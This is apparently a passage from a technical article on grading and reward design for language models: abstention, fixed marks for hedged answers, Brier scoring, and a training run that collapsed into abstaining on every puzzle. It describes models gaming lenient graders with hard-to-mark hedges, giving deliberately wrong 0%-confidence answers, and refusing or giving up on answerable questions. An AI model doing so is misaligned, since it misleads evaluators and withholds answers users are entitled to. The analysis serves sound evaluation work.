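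Software can detect a plain "I don't know" much more easily than a hedge, such as a reply about the complexity of a puzzle. The researchers used this to pass puzzles between models automatically. They sent each puzzle to their most cautious model first and passed it to a bolder one whenever the model abstained. This gave 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle.

Neither team counted hedged answers. The SimpleQA grades have no category for them. The training experiments recorded right answers, wrong answers, "I don't know" and formatting errors, and they required a final answer in a fixed format, which left little room to hedge. There is fairly good evidence that penalising abstention less than errors increases abstention, but it is still only a prediction that the extra abstentions would replace empty hedging.

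### Giving useful hedges their own marks

Grading the candidate removes the reward for empty hedging, but also removes any reward for useful hedging. A wrong answer after "I think" loses as many points as the same answer stated as fact, although OpenAI ranks the hedged answer higher.

The developer can restore the difference by giving hedged answers their own fixed marks. The table compares this scheme with the earlier ones, using averages from the worked example with a lenient grader.

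| Outcome, best to worst | Equal penalties, lenient grader | Free abstention, lenient grader | Free abstention, candidate marked | Free abstention, fixed marks for hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| No answer | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Confident wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If abstaining carries no penalty and the grader is lenient, the outcomes also score in the right order on average. But that order depends on the grader's mistakes, so a model can raise its score by choosing hedges that are harder to mark. Under fixed marks, every wrong hedged answer loses 0.4 points, however the model words it.

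With the marks in the last column, the model should abstain below a confidence of one third, hedge between one third and three quarters, and commit above that. A reader could then take "I think" to mean a confidence of roughly 33–75%. But if a right hedged answer scored 0.95 and a wrong one lost only 0.1, hedging would be the best choice at every confidence from about 10% to 95%, and the reader would learn almost nothing from it.

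### Scoring stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number, which is more informative than "I think". Under a *proper scoring rule*, a model gets its best average score by stating its true confidence. The best-known example, the Brier score, penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong.

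Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it outputs a confidence of 60%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. At 90%, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, and at 50% it is 0.25. Overstating and understating its confidence both increase its average penalty.

This rule rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately, but not for giving a good answer. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state a confidence of 0% and receive no penalty, whereas an answer given with an honest confidence of 60% is penalised whether it is right or wrong. The easiest reply of this kind is "I don't know", because it never matches the answer key. A reward based only on the Brier score would therefore favour abstaining, or giving a deliberately wrong answer, whenever the model has any doubt.

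The obvious fix is to add a point for a right answer. A model that honestly states its confidence p then scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This is above zero whenever the model has any chance of being right, so its best guess scores higher on average than a reply that is certainly wrong.

The repair fails if the developer gives the confidence penalty too much weight. If the penalty counts double, the average score for an answer with honestly stated confidence p becomes p − 2p(1 − p). At a confidence of 30%, this is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, still scores 0, so it beats an honest attempt whenever the model's confidence is below 50%. The score doesn't distinguish an honest abstention from a false statement marked "0% sure", though it may be reasonable to want the model to abstain at those confidence levels. A fixed deduction for every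 wrong answer would separate the two, if the grader treats "I don't know" as an abstention and scores it zero. The deduction doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so stating its true confidence still earns the model the highest average score for any answer it chooses to give.

There is a little evidence on how confidence scoring compares with penalties for errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a model to state its confidence on the same mathematics problems and used a threshold to decide when it should abstain. This model did as well as Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty and worse when they did, especially when the penalty was high. The comparison comes from the developers of Reinforced Hesitation. Stated confidence also lets each reader apply a different threshold to the same answer, an advantage the comparison doesn't measure.

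Numerical confidence estimates may also be unwelcome in ordinary conversation. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages by default and to use phrases such as "I think" and "It might be". A developer can have the model write its confidence as a number in a separate field during training, but still has to check that the wording of the visible reply matches that number.

### When a model stops answering

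The copy of the logic-puzzle model trained with a 20-point penalty for errors ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With that penalty, answering is worthwhile only above about 95% confidence, so frequent abstention was to be expected. But constant abstention, which scores zero, was not the best available policy. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20.

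This is probably because the model learns to abstain before it learns to solve the puzzles. Early in training it is still bad at them. If it is right 60% of the time, answering averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.4, so nearly every "I don't know" scores far higher than the average answer in its group. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the model learns nothing from that group.

The copy with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. After about 80 training steps, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. If the model writes eight replies to each puzzle and abstains independently 97% of the time, about 22% of the groups still contain at least one answer, and a correct one will stand out. If it abstains 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups contain an answer. This would explain why one copy recovered and the other didn't, though the researchers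 didn't test it.

If that explanation is correct, the developer should start with a low penalty for errors and raise it in stages, so that the model learns the task before errors are penalised heavily. The mathematics experiment began with a short period of ordinary training, and the model kept answering most questions even with a penalty of 10. The experiment didn't test a penalty of 20, so it doesn't show that the early training prevented a collapse. The developer can also forbid abstention on a small share of training questions, so that the model keeps producing answers that can be rewarded or penalised.

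A model can also stop answering questions on just one subject, as Llama did with the capitals of former states after training with an overly strict judge. Removing the penalty for abstaining makes this more likely, because a right answer that the judge wrongly rejects now scores worse than "I don't know". The developer should track abstentions by subject and make the model answer a sample of the questions it declined. If it gets most of them right, the penalty for wrong answers is too high or the judge is too strict.

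A low penalty for abstaining can also encourage a model to give up too early. OpenAI marks "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when the user has asked a difficult mathematics question, but sees only minor issues in a reply that tries two approaches and admits that both failed. A score based on the final answer would be the same for both replies. Giving the model harder questions with a higher reward for solving them might help, but a developer would have to test that.

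### Why a penalty on hedge words is a poor substitute

Deducting points for words like "possibly" instead would penalise honest doubt as much as empty hedging. The deduction is easy to calculate, though, and *ClaimDiff-RL* used one to halve the rate of hedging phrases in image captions.

With the fixed marks for hedged answers and no deduction, the model should hedge when its confidence is between 0.33 and 0.75. Deducting a further 0.1 points from every hedged answer narrows that range to about 0.42 to 0.63. A model that is 70% sure should then drop "I think" and state its answer as fact, although it will be wrong three times in ten. If the grader marks only the candidate, even a tiny deduction makes hedging score worse than committing at every level of confidence.

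Some hedges are also the most accurate way to answer. OpenAI tells its models to use "about", "around" or a range for numbers they are unsure of. Asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, a model should say "over 100" or "100–150", and giving an exact figure of 127 is a violation. Scoring hedges with a word list that contains "about" and "around" would penalise answers that follow this guidance, but not the invented figure.

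A fairer penalty would apply only when the model hedges an answer it is sure of. GRPO already produces several replies to each question, so the developer can use their agreement as a rough measure of confidence with little extra computation. If seven of eight replies give 1889 and the other is "the date depends on what counts as opening", the hedged reply should lose points. If the eight replies contain six different years, a hedge is justified, though "I don't know" would probably be better. Eight replies give only a crude estimate, so the deduction should be small.

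### An order of work

Someone revising a benchmark or a training reward could proceed as follows:

1. *Set the cost of an error.* Decide how many right answers it would take to make up for one wrong one, and use that number as L. If users' needs vary, choose several values, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9.
2. *Rescore old replies.* If the developer has kept the grades, it takes only arithmetic to see how the new rule would have ranked earlier models. A large change in the ranking shows how much the old rule rewarded guessing.
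3. *Write a rule for every kind of reply.* It should cover single hedged candidates, lists, ranges, vague answers, meta-commentary and requests for clarification. None of them should score higher than "I don't know" just because the grader can't tell whether it is wrong.
4. *Audit the grader under the new rules.* Put the measured credit and escape rates into the formulas above to see at which confidence levels hedging still scores best. If the range is wide, fix the grader before changing the penalty.
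5. *For a benchmark, state the rule in the prompt.* Report the shares of right, wrong, hedged and unanswered questions next to the score. It is also worth running the test without the rule because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, users rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers.
6. *For a training reward, begin with a small penalty.* Raise it once the model answers reasonably well, and stop if abstention jumps in any subject. Keep a control run with the old reward, and repeat both runs several times.
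7. *Test the trained model on ordinary questions.* Count hedged answers and abstentions separately, and make the model choose an answer wherever it gave neither a plain answer nor a plain "I don't know". If hedging has fallen but confident errors have risen, the new scoring has only replaced vague replies with fabrications.
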